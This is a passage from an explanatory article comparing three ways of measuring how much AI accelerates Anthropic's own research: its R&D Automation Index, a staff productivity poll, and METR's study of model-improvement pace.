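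On September 17, 2026, Anthropic introduced a more ambitious measure, its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that AI "leads" work at this level. Anthropic rated its AI research and development using internal records, including Slack messages. It put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found none at AL5.

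The index measures the share of work that AI does, so it doesn't rely on anyone imagining a world without AI or on who chooses to answer a survey. But that share is hard to convert into speed. If Claude had removed all the human time from that 26% and changed nothing else, the company would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real figure would be lower if supervising Claude takes time, and higher if Claude also speeds up the rest of the work. An index based on written records may also miss work that people do in conversation.

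Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decides which sessions succeeded. These measures avoid the optimism of staff but may introduce a model's biases, which are harder to ask about. Staff could help by rating a random sample of tasks they had worked on. People are probably better at saying whether they or Claude led a recent task than at estimating how much AI has multiplied their output.

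Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measures like this one.

The third approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this in the November study, which found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. According to Zvi, METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

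| Measure | What it tells you | Who rates it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff poll, March 2026 | How much more each person produces than without AI | Staff | About 4 times |
| R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | Share of research work that AI leads | Anthropic's models | 26% |
| Trend in model capabilities, November 2026 | How much faster models improve than before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's scores | About 2 times |

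The November result makes the staff's estimate look less inflated than it did in spring. By Redwood's formula, AI would have to make staff about 4.7 times as fast to multiply the pace of progress by 1.9 on its own. If AI caused only a little over half of the increase, it would have to make staff about 2.8 times as fast. Making staff 1.55 times as fast, as Redwood guessed AI did, would have raised the pace by less than 20%.

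That doesn't prove that staff were right in March. They have used stronger models since then, and METR's range for the increase in pace is about 1.3 to 3 times. The baselines also differ, since staff compared themselves with having no AI, while METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in a period when staff already used AI. Even Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's report and had seen the unredacted evidence, wrote in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".
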